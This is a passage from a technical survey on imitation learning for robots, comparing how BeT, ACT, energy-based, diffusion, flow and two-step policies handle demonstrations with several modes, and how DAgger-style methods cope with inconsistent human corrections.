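2. Describe each recorded action by its cluster and its offset from that cluster's centre.
3. Train a transformer on recent observations to predict a probability for each cluster and an offset for every cluster. The squared error applies only to the offset of the cluster that the teacher's action belongs to.
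4. To act, draw a cluster, then add its predicted offset to its centre.

With two clusters centred on −0.5 and +0.5, a recorded action of −0.43 becomes "left cluster, offset +0.07". The offset prediction averages only over teachers who went left, which removes their tremor.

The block-pushing task tests whether a policy can keep to one choice long enough to finish the task. A robot must push two blocks into two squares, and a scripted controller gave 1,000 demonstrations, choosing the first block and the target squares at random. BeT pushed both blocks into squares in 71% of attempts. None of the six other methods got one block into a square in more than 1% of attempts, and many of their policies kept switching between strategies. BeT reached for the red block first in 54% of attempts, close to the 50% in the data. In the driving simulator, however, it went left in 34% of attempts and right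 in 64%, although the demonstrations were evenly split.

Shafiullah and colleagues also changed individual parts of the method. The table gives each variant's score as a percentage of the full model's.

| Variant | Driving | Block pushing | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offsets | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Evenly spaced bins instead of clusters | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Mixture density network as output | 30% | 83% | 86% |

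Leaving out the offsets reduced performance most in the kitchen environment, where actions have the most dimensions and a cluster centre approximates them more crudely. The mixture density network did worse than BeT in every environment, and much worse in driving.

BeT can still average two strategies if their actions fall in the same cluster. K-means clusters all actions in the dataset together rather than separately for each observation, so large movements determine most of the clusters. If a task has two ways to insert a peg that differ by a few millimetres, both may fall in one cluster, and the predicted offset then produces an action between them.

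Its successor, VQ-BeT, replaced k-means with discrete codes that a network learns before the policy is trained to use them. Datres and colleagues tried learned codes without this separate stage. Their policy matched or beat every other method on two synthetic tasks with sixteen routes, but some training runs failed completely on a task with only four. At run time, it also drew codes uniformly at random, regardless of the observation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about VQ-BeT, though it suggests that the separate stage is worth keeping.

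### Latent codes and ACT

A *latent-variable policy* gives the network an extra input z, the latent code, to represent whatever the observation leaves open. It has three parts:

- The *encoder* sees the demonstrated action during training and outputs a distribution over codes, from which training draws z.
- The *decoder* is the policy itself. It receives the observation and z and predicts the action.
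- The *prior* is the distribution that supplies z at run time, when there is no demonstrated action to encode. It is often a standard Gaussian.

In the obstacle example, the encoder might map demonstrations that pass on the left to codes near −1 and those that pass on the right to codes near +1. The decoder then has only one strategy to predict for each code, so ordinary regression works.

The codes also have to resemble those from the prior. If the encoder put left passes at −10 and right passes at +10, the decoder would do well in training. But a standard Gaussian almost never produces such values, so at run time the decoder would receive codes it had never seen. Training therefore adds a penalty:

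loss = reconstruction error + β · KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, and β sets its weight in the loss. If β is too large, the encoder produces the same distribution of codes for every action. The code z then contains no information about the action, so the decoder goes back to predicting the average or the median.

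The best-known policy of this kind is ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers). Zhao, Kumar and colleagues built it for a two-armed robot that costs less than $20,000 (*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, 2023). ACT predicts 100 actions at a time for 14 joints and grippers, trains on absolute error and uses a latent code of 32 numbers. With 50 demonstrations per task, it put a battery into a remote control in 96% of attempts and opened a sliding zip bag in 88%.

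At run time, ACT always sets z to zero, the prior's mean, instead of sampling it, so it produces the same chunk every time for a given observation. The code can help during training, but it cannot make the robot alternate between strategies.

Zhao and colleagues compared ACT with BeT and with RT-1, a transformer policy that outputs bins, on two simulated tasks. In one, the robot hands a cube from one arm to the other. In the second, it joins a peg and a socket in mid-air.

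| Policy | Cube, scripted data | Cube, human data | Peg, scripted data | Peg, human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 86% | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| BeT | 27% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| RT-1 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues chose continuous actions for precision, but the table doesn't show that bins caused the low scores of BeT and RT-1. Those methods also predicted one action at a time, and ACT's average over the four columns fell from 44% to 1% when it did the same (both measured without averaging overlapping chunks).

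#### Does the code help with human data?

All three policies did worse on human demonstrations than on scripted ones, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the variability of human behaviour. The latent code was meant to handle this. In their test, removing the encoder reduced ACT's average success on human data from 35.3% to 2%, which became the main evidence that the code helps.

Kang (2026) repeated the test in *The Latent That Never Was* and could not reproduce the drop. The table shows success rates from the original code after 100,000 training steps, averaged over three training runs.

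| Task and data | With encoder | Without encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, human | 78.8% | 74.5% |
| Peg, human | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| Cube, scripted | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Peg, scripted | 50.4% | 48.8% |

These policies trained on compressed copies of the camera images. With the original images and 10,000 training steps, the encoder raised success on human data by an average of 3.3 points over ten pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from −7.0 to +13.6. The encoder could therefore still help or harm modestly, but no result in the re-run was close to 2%. The cause of the original result is still unknown, partly because Zhao and colleagues did not report how long they trained the policies in that comparison. The original figure is not reliable evidence that latent codes handle inconsistent teachers.

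### How a large β erases modes

Datres and colleagues derive a limit on β. To identify which of K equally likely modes a demonstration belongs to, the code must carry log K nats of information about the action. This information cannot exceed the average KL divergence D, so D must be at least log K.

Training can also ignore the code entirely, which makes D zero and leaves only a reconstruction error, C. The best solution can't have a higher loss than this, so β · D is at most C. Combining the two conditions gives

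β ≤ C / log K

Above this value, even perfectly optimised training cannot produce a code that reliably separates the modes.

At the obstacle, a policy that ignores the code has an absolute error of about 0.5. If the code reveals the side, tremor still leaves an error of 0.08. With two modes, log K is 0.69, so separating the sides reduces the error by 0.42 but adds at least 0.69 · β to the loss. This lowers the total loss only if β is below 0.61.

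That number depends on how the loss is scaled. With squared error, the saving is 0.25 and the limit is 0.36. If the loss is an average over 14 numbers and only the steering differs between strategies, the saving in absolute error is divided by 14 and the limit falls to 0.043. A value of β from another project is therefore a poor guide unless the loss, the units and the chunk length also match.

Datres and colleagues tested the limit on β in a synthetic task with two routes. Allowing a 10% error in recovering the mode reduced the information required from 0.69 to 0.37 nats. With C at 0.459, the limit was 1.25.

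| β | KL divergence | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.63 nats | 77% |
| 0.01 | 1.25 nats | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.67 nats | 90% |
| 0.31 | 0.11 nats | 17% |
| 0.62 and above | 0 | 0% |

The policy failed well below the limit because the formula assumes a good code could reduce the reconstruction error to zero, but in practice 0.29 of it remained. At the low end, a β of 0.001 probably let the codes drift too far from the prior.

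One suggested way to choose β is to train once with a β small enough to preserve the modes, then measure that run's reconstruction error R and KL divergence D. If C is the reconstruction error when the model ignores the code, ignoring it gives a lower loss than this solution once β exceeds (C − R)/D. Setting β to half that threshold leaves some margin. In this task, the threshold is 0.25, so the recommended β is 0.125.

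#### ACT's default setting

ACT's default β is 10, and Datres and colleagues warn that this is likely to produce unimodal policies. The KL term's effective weight is even larger than 10 suggests, because ACT averages the absolute error over all 1,400 numbers in a chunk but sums the KL divergence over the 32 numbers in the code. Encoding a choice between two equally likely strategies would add at least 6.9 to the loss. Kang measured a total reconstruction error of about 0.09, so even eliminating that error would not offset the increase.

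Measurements of trained policies are consistent with this. At β = 10, replacing the encoder's code with zero hardly changed the reconstruction error, so the decoder was not using the code.

A smaller β doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kang built a dataset in which a coin flip decides whether the robot hands over the cube high or low, and nothing in the early observations reveals the result. The code still gave little benefit at β = 0.001. At 0.00001, it reduced the reconstruction error early in the task by 76% to 83%, yet the robot succeeded less often than one trained without an encoder, probably because the decoder had learned to rely on the code, which ACT replaces with zero at run time. Anyone who lowers β to preserve several strategies should therefore also draw z from the prior instead of setting it to zero.

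Datres and colleagues did both in the tissue-grasping task, setting β to 0.01 and using a prior whose centre depends on the observation. This policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and used both sides of the sensitive area.

The limit on β applies when the penalty compares each action's codes with the prior. Some methods instead pool the codes of many actions and compare only the pool with the prior, so left and right passes can occupy different parts of the prior without increasing the penalty. But the prior may then also produce codes that belong to no strategy. On four synthetic tasks, one such method produced valid paths 72% of the time with codes from the encoder and 57% with codes from the prior. With the ordinary penalty, the figures were 65% and 61%.

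### Choosing one mode on purpose

If every strategy in the data is safe, a policy only needs one of them. *Adversarial Behavioral Cloning*, or ABC, the method Hudson and colleagues propose, trains a policy with a single output to settle on one mode:

1. Pair the recorded observations with random actions.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to give high scores to the teachers' actions and low scores to the random ones.
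3. Adjust the policy so that its actions get higher scores.
4. From time to time, add the policy's own actions to the low-scoring examples, retrain the discriminator and continue.

An action between two modes gets a low score because teachers never took it. In a simple test with demonstrated actions clustered around −1 and +1, behaviour cloning output −0.07, while ABC moved to one of the clusters.

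Whether a policy covers all the modes or chooses one depends on which mistakes the loss penalizes. Maximum likelihood penalizes a policy for giving low probability to actions that teachers took. A *mode-seeking* loss penalizes it for producing actions that teachers rarely took. The KL divergence can measure either mistake, depending on the order of the two distributions. The table compares two single-Gaussian policies with the teachers, who split evenly at the obstacle.

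| Policy | Penalty for missing teachers' actions | Penalty for actions teachers rarely took |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, width 0.51 | 0.94 nats | 3.7 nats |
| Centre −0.5, width 0.1 | 24 nats | 0.69 nats |

The wide Gaussian centred on the obstacle scores much better under maximum likelihood, while passing on the left scores better under a mode-seeking loss. Hudson and colleagues leave open exactly how ABC's objective relates to the mode-seeking loss, but their policy showed mode-seeking behaviour in experiments.

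Mode-seeking is also useful when some recordings are random errors, as in the earlier test with the simulated one-legged robot. With clean expert data, ABC earned a reward of 622 on that task, compared with 631 for behaviour cloning, so protecting against random errors reduced the reward only slightly.

As with filtering the data down to one strategy, the robot has no alternative if something blocks its usual route, and hidden context remains a problem. ABC also doesn't let the engineer choose the policy's mode. Training moves the policy towards higher scores from wherever it starts, so it may end up at a strategy that few teachers used.

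A mixture density network offers more control, because the engineer can choose between actions after training. The engineer can inspect the components and always execute the one with the largest weight unless that route is blocked, then switch to another. ABC doesn't require setting the number of components, but it does require training two networks against each other, and the published tests cover only small simulated problems.

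## Generating actions with energy-based, diffusion and flow policies

Bins, mixtures and latent codes restrict the shape of the output in advance, for example by fixing the number of components. Energy-based, diffusion and flow policies avoid this by starting from random candidates or noise and improving them until they resemble a teacher's action. They can represent any number of modes in principle, but they need several passes through the network for each decision.

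### Implicit behavioural cloning

*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) uses a network that scores actions instead of one that outputs an action directly. The network takes an observation s and a candidate action a and returns a number, the *energy* E(s, a), which is low if the action suits the observation. To act, the policy searches for the action with the lowest energy.

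Energies correspond to probabilities:

p(a | s) = exp(−E(s, a)) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the integral of exp(−E) over all possible actions, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the obstacle, with evenly split teachers, the energy from a perfectly trained network has minima near −0.5 and +0.5. The energy at 0, where the vehicle crashes, is 11.8 higher than at either minimum.

Training works as follows:

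1. Take a recorded observation and action.
2. Draw other actions for the same observation, to serve as counterexamples.
3. Compute exp(−E) for the recorded action and for each counterexample, and work out the recorded action's share of the total.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the negative logarithm of that share.

With nine counterexamples and equal energies, the recorded action's share is 1/10 and the loss is 2.30. Lowering the recorded action's energy by 3 raises its share to 69% and reduces the loss to 0.37.

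There are several ways to search for a low-energy action. One is to draw many random candidates, keep the best and sample more candidates near them. Another is Langevin sampling, which moves a candidate toward lower energy in small steps, with random noise added to each.

A perfect search for the lowest-energy action always picks the same mode. If 70% of teachers go left, the energy minimum on the left is lower by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the vehicle always goes left. Sampling actions according to their probabilities would send it right 30% of the time.

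Florence and colleagues compared this method with a mixture density network and a squared-error policy on a simulated robot that pushes a block. All three learned from 2,000 demonstrations by a scripted controller.

| Task and input | Energy-based | Mixture density | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, positions | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Two targets, positions | 99.0% | 99.7% | 89.7% |
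| One target, camera images | 100% | 10.0% | 87.0% |

Energy-based policies can outperform squared-error policies even when demonstrations don't conflict. Florence and colleagues showed this on a task in which the teacher heads for one goal and, on reaching it, abruptly switches to the next. Energy-based policies succeeded 95% of the time with up to 16 action dimensions, while squared-error policies matched that rate only with up to eight. Where the teacher switches, a regression network outputs intermediate commands. An energy-based policy can switch abruptly too, because a slight change in the observation can make a different minimum of the energy function the lowest.

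*Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities* (2025) applies the method to driving, where averaging the modes could send a vehicle straight ahead when it should turn.

### Why energy-based training is unstable

The likelihood of a recorded action depends on Z(s), which *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) writes as an integral over every possible action. Training can only estimate this integral, using the counterexamples. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe this estimate as a known cause of unstable training.

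A rough calculation shows why the estimate is difficult. Suppose plausible actions cover a fifth of the range of each number in the action, and training draws counterexamples uniformly. If the action is a single number, one counterexample in five is plausible. With 14 numbers, as on ACT's two-armed robot, only about one in six billion is. The network then learns to reject obviously bad actions but gets almost no information about which plausible action is best.

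Training can instead draw counterexamples from the actions to which the network currently assigns low energy. These are more informative, but they change whenever the network does, and a poor sampler produces misleading ones. Some may also be valid actions. At the obstacle, the sampler may draw a right pass as a counterexample to a recorded left pass. Training then raises the energy of a safe manoeuvre until a recording of a right pass lowers it again.

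In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026) compared several policies on four simulated tasks while a scripted teacher corrected the robot. The energy-based policy averaged 58% success and a diffusion policy averaged 96%. The two were close on Push-T, at 89% and 92%, but when two arms had to lift an object together, the energy-based policy never succeeded and the diffusion policy reached 99%.

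### How a diffusion policy produces an action

A diffusion policy learns the slope of the energy instead of the energy itself. Taking the logarithm of the formula for p(a | s) gives

log p(a | s) = −E(s, a) − log Z(s)

Z(s) is the same for every action, so it disappears from the slope with respect to a. Training therefore needs neither the integral nor the counterexamples.

The steps are:

1. Take a recorded action chunk and pick a noise level k at random.
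2. Add random noise of that strength to the chunk.
3. Give the network the noisy chunk, the noise level and the observation, and train it to predict the added noise. The loss is the squared error of this prediction.

To act, the policy starts with a chunk that is pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts:

Aₖ₋₁ = α · (Aₖ − γ · ε(s, Aₖ, k) + new noise)

Here ε is the network's prediction, γ is the step size and α is a scaling factor. γ, α and the amount of new noise all depend on the noise level. Subtracting the predicted noise moves the chunk towards actions that teachers took more often. The random start largely determines which mode the chunk ends up in, although the new noise can still move it to another.

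Chi and colleagues tested diffusion policy on 15 tasks and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods. On Push-T, it could push from either side and kept to one side within each rollout. An energy-based policy and a mixture policy favoured one side, while BeT kept switching between sides. Drawing a whole chunk of actions at once helps a policy keep to one side.

The diffusion policy also worked better when its actions were target positions instead of velocities, whereas BeT and BC-RNN worked worse. Chi and colleagues suspect that modes are more distinct when actions are positions.

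The 46.9% figure overstates the benefit of diffusion itself, because the earlier methods also used different networks. Pan and colleagues found that regression performed about as well as diffusion on most tasks when both used the same networks.

### Flow policies

Flow policies mix noise and action along a straight line. Let z be random noise from a standard Gaussian and a the recorded action. For a time t between 0 and 1, the mixture is

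x = t·a + (1 − t)·z

so x is pure noise at t = 0 and the recorded action at t = 1. The network receives x, t and the observation, and trains with squared error to predict the velocity a − z, which points from the noise to the action. To act, the policy draws a random z and follows the predicted velocity in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1. It adds no new noise on the way, so the observation and the starting point fully determine the action.

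Many current robot models use flow, most notably vision-language-action models, which build on networks pretrained on images and text. Datres and colleagues list π0.5 and SmolVLA, both from 2025, among the models that generate actions with a flow solver. Pan and colleagues cite models from Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA as evidence that industry uses flow.

### Why squared error does not average the modes here

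Diffusion and flow policies also train with squared error, so their networks still learn averages. But the network receives the partly noised action x as well as the observation, so it averages only over the recordings that could have produced that x. When x is mostly noise, those recordings include both modes. When little noise is left, x shows which mode the action belongs to, and the other mode no longer contributes to the average.

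The obstacle example can be worked out exactly if half the teachers steer −0.5 and half +0.5, with no tremor. A given x can come from a right pass with noise (x − 0.5t)/(1 − t) or from a left pass with noise (x + 0.5t)/(1 − t). Comparing how likely these two noise values are under a standard Gaussian gives odds of exp(t·x/(1 − t)²) in favour of the right pass. The expected action is therefore

E[a | x, t] = 0.5 · tanh(0.5·t·x / (1 − t)²)

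Tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches −1 or +1 for large negative or positive inputs. At t = 0, the expected action is 0 for every x. At t = 0.5 and x = 0.1, the expected action is about 0.05, still close to a collision. At t = 0.9 and the same x, it is about 0.5, a right pass.

The best velocity follows from this. Solving the mixture for z gives a − z = (a − x)/(1 − t), so the network should predict

(E[a | x, t] − x) / (1 − t)

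At this velocity, x would reach the expected action at t = 1 if the expected action stayed the same. The table shows a policy that takes ten equal steps from z = 0.4.

| Time t | Position x | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | |

At first the policy moves toward 0, the action a regression policy would predict, but it goes only a tenth of the way before making a new prediction. As t grows, the small positive value of x becomes stronger evidence for a right pass, and the path turns around. A start at −0.4 leads to a left pass in the same way. If 70% of the teachers go left, every start below 0.52 leads to a left pass, and these make up 70% of random starts.

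The number of steps matters a lot. A policy that takes a single step outputs the first expected action, which is 0. The next table shows how often the final command lies between −0.3 and +0.3, assuming perfect network predictions.

| Steps | Commands between −0.3 and +0.3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.6% |

Pan and colleagues illustrate the same effect on Push-T. With more steps, their flow policy's sampled paths went around the side of the T-shaped block instead of colliding with it.

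### Smoothness limits the number of modes

A flow policy turns each random starting point into an action. Nearby starting points usually lead to similar actions, but somewhere between those that lead left around an obstacle and those that lead right, the action has to change abruptly. If it changes gradually, some starting points lead to a collision.

Datres and colleagues prove a limit based on this. Let L be the largest ratio between a change in the action and the change in the random start that caused it, known as the Lipschitz constant. Let Δ be the smallest gap between two modes, and N the number of modes that each receive a probability above τ. Then

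N ≤ 1 + ⌊ 2(√(2π)·|Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π)·τ) · L/Δ ⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and Φ⁻¹(τ) is the value that a standard Gaussian falls below with probability τ. The limit means that a smooth map cannot give much probability to many modes that lie far apart. But the limit is loose. For τ = 0.01, it allows about 545·L/Δ modes beyond the first, so even a very smooth map could cover sixteen.

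A second result is more useful in practice, because it includes the probability B that the policy produces an action outside every mode:

L · B ≥ (N − 1) · (Δ/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian. At the obstacle, count every command of −0.2 or below as a left pass and every command of +0.2 or above as a right pass, so Δ is 0.4. If each side is to get more than 30% of the draws, the right-hand side is 0.07. Keeping commands in the gap below 1% then requires L to be at least 7. In other words, there must be places where changing the random start by 0.1 changes the steering by about 0.7 or more.

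Datres and colleagues measured this trade-off on their four synthetic navigation tasks, with one flow policy per task. Their steepness measurement is the largest value they found, so the true maximum may be higher.

| Task | Valid routes | Steepness, L/Δ | Invalid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around an obstacle | 2 | 7.9 | 0% |
| Two choices in a row | 4 | 17.7 | 0.1% |
| Goals in a circle | 16 | 2.6 | 53% |
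| Parallel corridors | 16 | 1.7 | 59% |

The less steep policies produced far more invalid paths, as the theory suggests. But their tasks were also harder, with sixteen routes each, and policies with latent codes succeeded in only about half of their attempts on those tasks. The measurements are therefore consistent with smoothness being the cause, but do not prove it. Regression failed every attempt on all four tasks.

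Making the network smoother can stabilise the training of such a policy, but too much smoothing can remove a mode or fill the gap between modes with invalid actions.

### Copying the teacher's noise

A perfectly trained flow policy shakes as much as its teachers do, whereas regression averages their tremor out.

One way to remove randomness from a flow policy's actions is to start from z = 0 every time instead of a random value. When the actions form a single Gaussian cluster, a perfectly trained flow policy then outputs the cluster's centre. Pan and colleagues found that this made little difference to success rates, which stayed at 97% on Push-T and 99% in the simulated kitchen and fell from 80% to 78% on tool hanging. However, when demonstrations are split evenly between the two sides of an obstacle, a sample that starts at zero stays at zero, and the vehicle crashes. It is therefore safe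 to remove the randomness only after checking the data for multiple modes.

Real networks can also fit individual recordings too closely. Li and colleagues consider this a particular risk for expressive policies and expect regression to be more robust, because it averages. They tested this by distorting the teacher's corrections. In one test, they added random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 times the distance between the robot's action and the teacher's. In the other, they rotated each correction by 45 degrees.

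| Policy | Accurate | Random noise | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | 58% | 27% | 43% |
| Diffusion | 96% | 34% | 40% |
| Regression | 78% | 17% | 28% |

Under random noise, diffusion lost nearly two thirds of its successes and regression lost more than three quarters. Regression also had the lowest success rate in both tests. Averaging removes noise only if there are enough recordings of similar situations, and here the noise was largest where the robot was most wrong and most needed correction. Diffusion policies are therefore sensitive to noisy teaching, but these results are no reason to expect that switching to regression would help.

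### Time needed for each decision

Each sampling step requires another pass through the network. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used a faster sampler at run time that needs only ten steps. Those ten steps took 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card, during which a vehicle at ALVINN's top speed of 20 miles per hour would travel 0.9 metres. The policy needs to process the observation only once per decision, and the robot waits once per chunk of actions instead of once per action. Datres and colleagues usually got the best results when the policy predicted chunks of about ten actions and the robot carried out two to five before predicting again.

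Newer methods try to produce the action in one step. Koo and colleagues train a network to turn noise directly into an action. Training pulls each generated action towards nearby recorded ones and pushes the generated actions apart, so that they don't all end up in the same mode. An ordinary flow policy run for one step produces the average instead. But a one-step network's output still has to change abruptly between modes, so the smoothness limit applies to it too.

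### Which part of the method improves performance?

Unlike regression policies, flow policies learn a distribution over actions, train with added noise, and build the action in several steps, each with its own training target. Pan and colleagues separated these three properties by building policies that have only some of them.

- The policy with only added noise receives random noise as an extra input during training but predicts the action in one step. It performed about as well as regression.
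- The policy with only several steps refines its first prediction without ever training on noisy input. It did worse than regression.
- The two-step policy combines added noise with a second step but doesn't learn a distribution. It performed about as well as flow.

The two-step policy, which they call the minimal iterative policy, minimises

‖π(s, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(s, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²

The network π takes the observation, a draft of the action and a number that indicates the step. The first term of the loss trains it to predict the action without a draft, and the second trains it to recover the action from a slightly noisy draft. At run time, the policy predicts a₀, feeds 0.9·a₀ back in as the draft and uses the result as its action, with no random choices.

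The second step needs noise. Without it, the draft during training is exactly 0.9 times the right answer, so the network can divide it by 0.9 and ignore the observation. At run time it would then return its first prediction unchanged, including any mistakes. With noise, dividing by 0.9 leaves an error, so the network has to use the observation to improve the draft. Pan and colleagues give the related explanation that the noise prepares the network for imperfect first predictions.

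The intermediate step also needs its own training target. When Pan and colleagues removed that target, or the network input that identifies the current step, the policy did worse than regression.

Their LIBERO comparison of squared and absolute error also included flow and the two-step policy. In each case they fine-tuned π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. The first three groups of tasks in the table vary the object, the goal and the arrangement, and the fourth contains long tasks.

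| Training | Object | Goal | Arrangement | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 78.0% |
| Absolute error | 95.2% | 88.0% | 95.8% | 62.4% |
| Flow, 10 steps | 97.4% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 81.6% |
| Two-step policy | 95.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 82.2% |

On average, the two-step policy reached 92.7%, flow 92.5%, squared error 90.6% and absolute error 85.4%. The two-step policy and flow were nearly equal, and squared error was only about two points behind. The choice between squared and absolute error mattered more than the choice between squared error and flow.

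#### Why refinement helps is still unclear

One possible explanation is that taking several steps lets a policy respond more sharply to small changes in the observation. Pan and colleagues prove that extra steps can increase this sensitivity only by a limited factor when the actions form a single mode of a suitable shape. For a Gaussian with variance v, the factor is √(1 + v), however many steps the policy takes.

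Regression, flow and the two-step policy had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, so better prediction isn't the explanation either. But when Pan and colleagues disturbed the robot so that it reached situations slightly outside the data, flow and the two-step policy produced actions closer than regression's to combinations of what the experts had done in neighbouring situations. This could explain the advantage on precise tasks, where a small error in the wrong direction ruins an insertion. Pan and colleagues do not know why refinement has this effect.

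Regression compared best with the other methods when the networks were small, and it gained less than they did from larger networks. On the tool-hanging task, its best result came from one of the simplest networks.

### When the modes are real

The ablation shows that, on benchmarks where conflicting actions are rare, a policy can perform as well as a flow policy without learning a distribution over actions. It does not establish that this works when demonstrators choose conflicting actions, and the two-step policy's formula gives a reason to doubt it.

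When demonstrations are evenly split between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, a perfectly trained first step outputs their average, 0. The second step receives 0 as its draft, which is equally compatible with both sides, so it returns 0 again and the vehicle crashes. A flow policy avoids this because its random starting point favours one side.

The two-step policy can do better than regression when one strategy clearly dominates, but it fails when the split is close to even. If 70% of teachers go left and there is no tremor, the first step gives −0.2. The second step receives −0.18, which is much closer to a noisy left pass than to a noisy right pass, and corrects it to −0.5. With the usual tremor of 0.1, the correction stops at about −0.37, because the network's input no longer determines how much of the difference comes from the teacher. If only 51% go left, the policy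 steers −0.2 even without tremor.

These calculations assume unlimited data at one observation. With sparse data, the first prediction may already be near one mode. Datres and colleagues did not try the two-step policy on tissue grasping, the real-robot task where regression always failed.

If the mode counts and repeated demonstrations show no real conflicts, regression with a modern network is a sensible first choice, and the two-step policy is worth trying for precise work. If they show a decision point with two incompatible actions, a flow or diffusion policy is safer, provided it starts from random noise and takes enough steps. Datres and colleagues also suggest using these policies over latent codes to reduce tuning time. The policies still need testing at several points during training, since one of the flow policies in that study collapsed late in training on a block-pushing task.

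## Learning from human corrections that contradict one another

Demonstrations show how a person does a task, but not how to recover from a half-trained policy's mistakes. A teacher who watches the policy act can supply examples of recovery. In *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, Welte and Rayyes (2025) report that policies are usually trained on demonstrations first and corrected afterwards, and that robots with fingered hands still rarely learn this way.

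Corrections can also contradict one another. The teacher is reacting to a machine, often late, and the machine's behaviour changes as it learns.

### Labelling every state

The best-known method is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record every observation it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher which action would have been right at each of these observations.
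4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat from step 2.

The total error can then grow in proportion to the number of steps rather than the square of that number. This guarantee depends on how well a policy can fit the teacher's answers, so it is weaker when the answers conflict.

Human corrections often contradict one another because the teacher has to steer a vehicle that doesn't respond. If the right command is −0.2, the teacher may turn the wheel to −0.2, see no effect, and turn further to −0.4 and then −0.6. The dataset then holds three different commands for almost the same view, and their average is −0.4, twice the right command. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) attributes poor labels to this apparent lag in the controls. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes delayed responses followed by over-correction.

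A teacher acts partly on what happened earlier, so the same view can get two different labels, as *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out. A teacher's standards can also change. Early in training, the teacher may accept a command of −0.3 that just clears the obstacle, then correct the same command to −0.5 a week later.

### Does labelling beat demonstrating?

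*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) compared DAgger with collecting more demonstrations. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. Each then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's attempts by using a mouse to mark the right movement on a half-speed video.

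The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with labels about 40%. To find out why, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to demonstrate the task again and then reproduce their own commands through the labelling interface. The correlation between the labels and the commands was 0.60 for rotation but only 0.22 for forward and backward movement, where the labels accounted for about 5% of the variance in the commands.

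Harder situations, as well as poor labels, could be a cause. The robot's mistakes put it in awkward positions, some of which required backing up or quickly changing direction. On held-out data of the same kind as their training data, the policies trained with labels had an average error of 3.4 mm, compared with 2.1 mm for the others. The study does not separate the effects of harder situations and worse labels. It also tested labelling after the event, which is harder than taking the controls.

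In simulations with an automated teacher on 100 random grid worlds, DAgger clearly beat learning from demonstrations when the policy was too simple to represent the teacher's behaviour, but the two did equally well with a more flexible policy. When labels were replaced with random ones 30% of the time, both methods learned more slowly but still matched the teacher. Human labelling errors are less likely to average out than these random ones.

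Even with a perfect teacher, DAgger can do worse than training on demonstrations. In another simulation, the robot's mistakes took it into a region where it weighed four times as much and needed different commands. The policy was a single linear rule that could not fit both regions. Demonstrations never entered the heavy region, so a policy trained on them matched the teacher, while DAgger's policy did not.

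### Letting the teacher take over

In Kelly and colleagues' human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the teacher watches and takes control only when necessary. Training uses only the stretches in which the teacher drives. The vehicle responds normally during those stretches, so the teacher has no reason to over-correct. HG-DAgger performed better than both DAgger and behaviour cloning in simulated and real driving.

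Late reactions are still a problem. If the vehicle heads straight for the obstacle and the teacher swerves at the last moment with a command of −0.9, the dataset contains the swerve but not the straight driving that made it necessary. The policy may therefore learn to swerve late.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, also use the time before the takeover. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, gives every action a cost Q(s, a), and the policy takes the action with the lowest cost. Training uses a threshold B and three kinds of data:

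- Actions that the teacher let pass should cost at most B. The loss is max(0, Q(s, a) − B).
- The robot's actions shortly before a takeover should cost more than B. The loss is max(0, B − Q(s, a)).
- The teacher's own action should cost less than any alternative a′. The loss is the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over the alternatives.

The policy therefore learns both to avoid approaching the obstacle and to swerve. On a driving task with a human expert, it learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving. In simulated driving, Spencer and colleagues' method clearly outperformed behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger.

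The engineer has to decide how much time counts as "shortly before". If the teacher needs half a second to react but the window covers only the last fifth of a second, the method counts most of the mistake as good driving. The method also assumes that the teacher steps in as soon as the robot leaves the acceptable range. A teacher who becomes stricter breaks this assumption, because the same action then appears among both the good and the bad examples.

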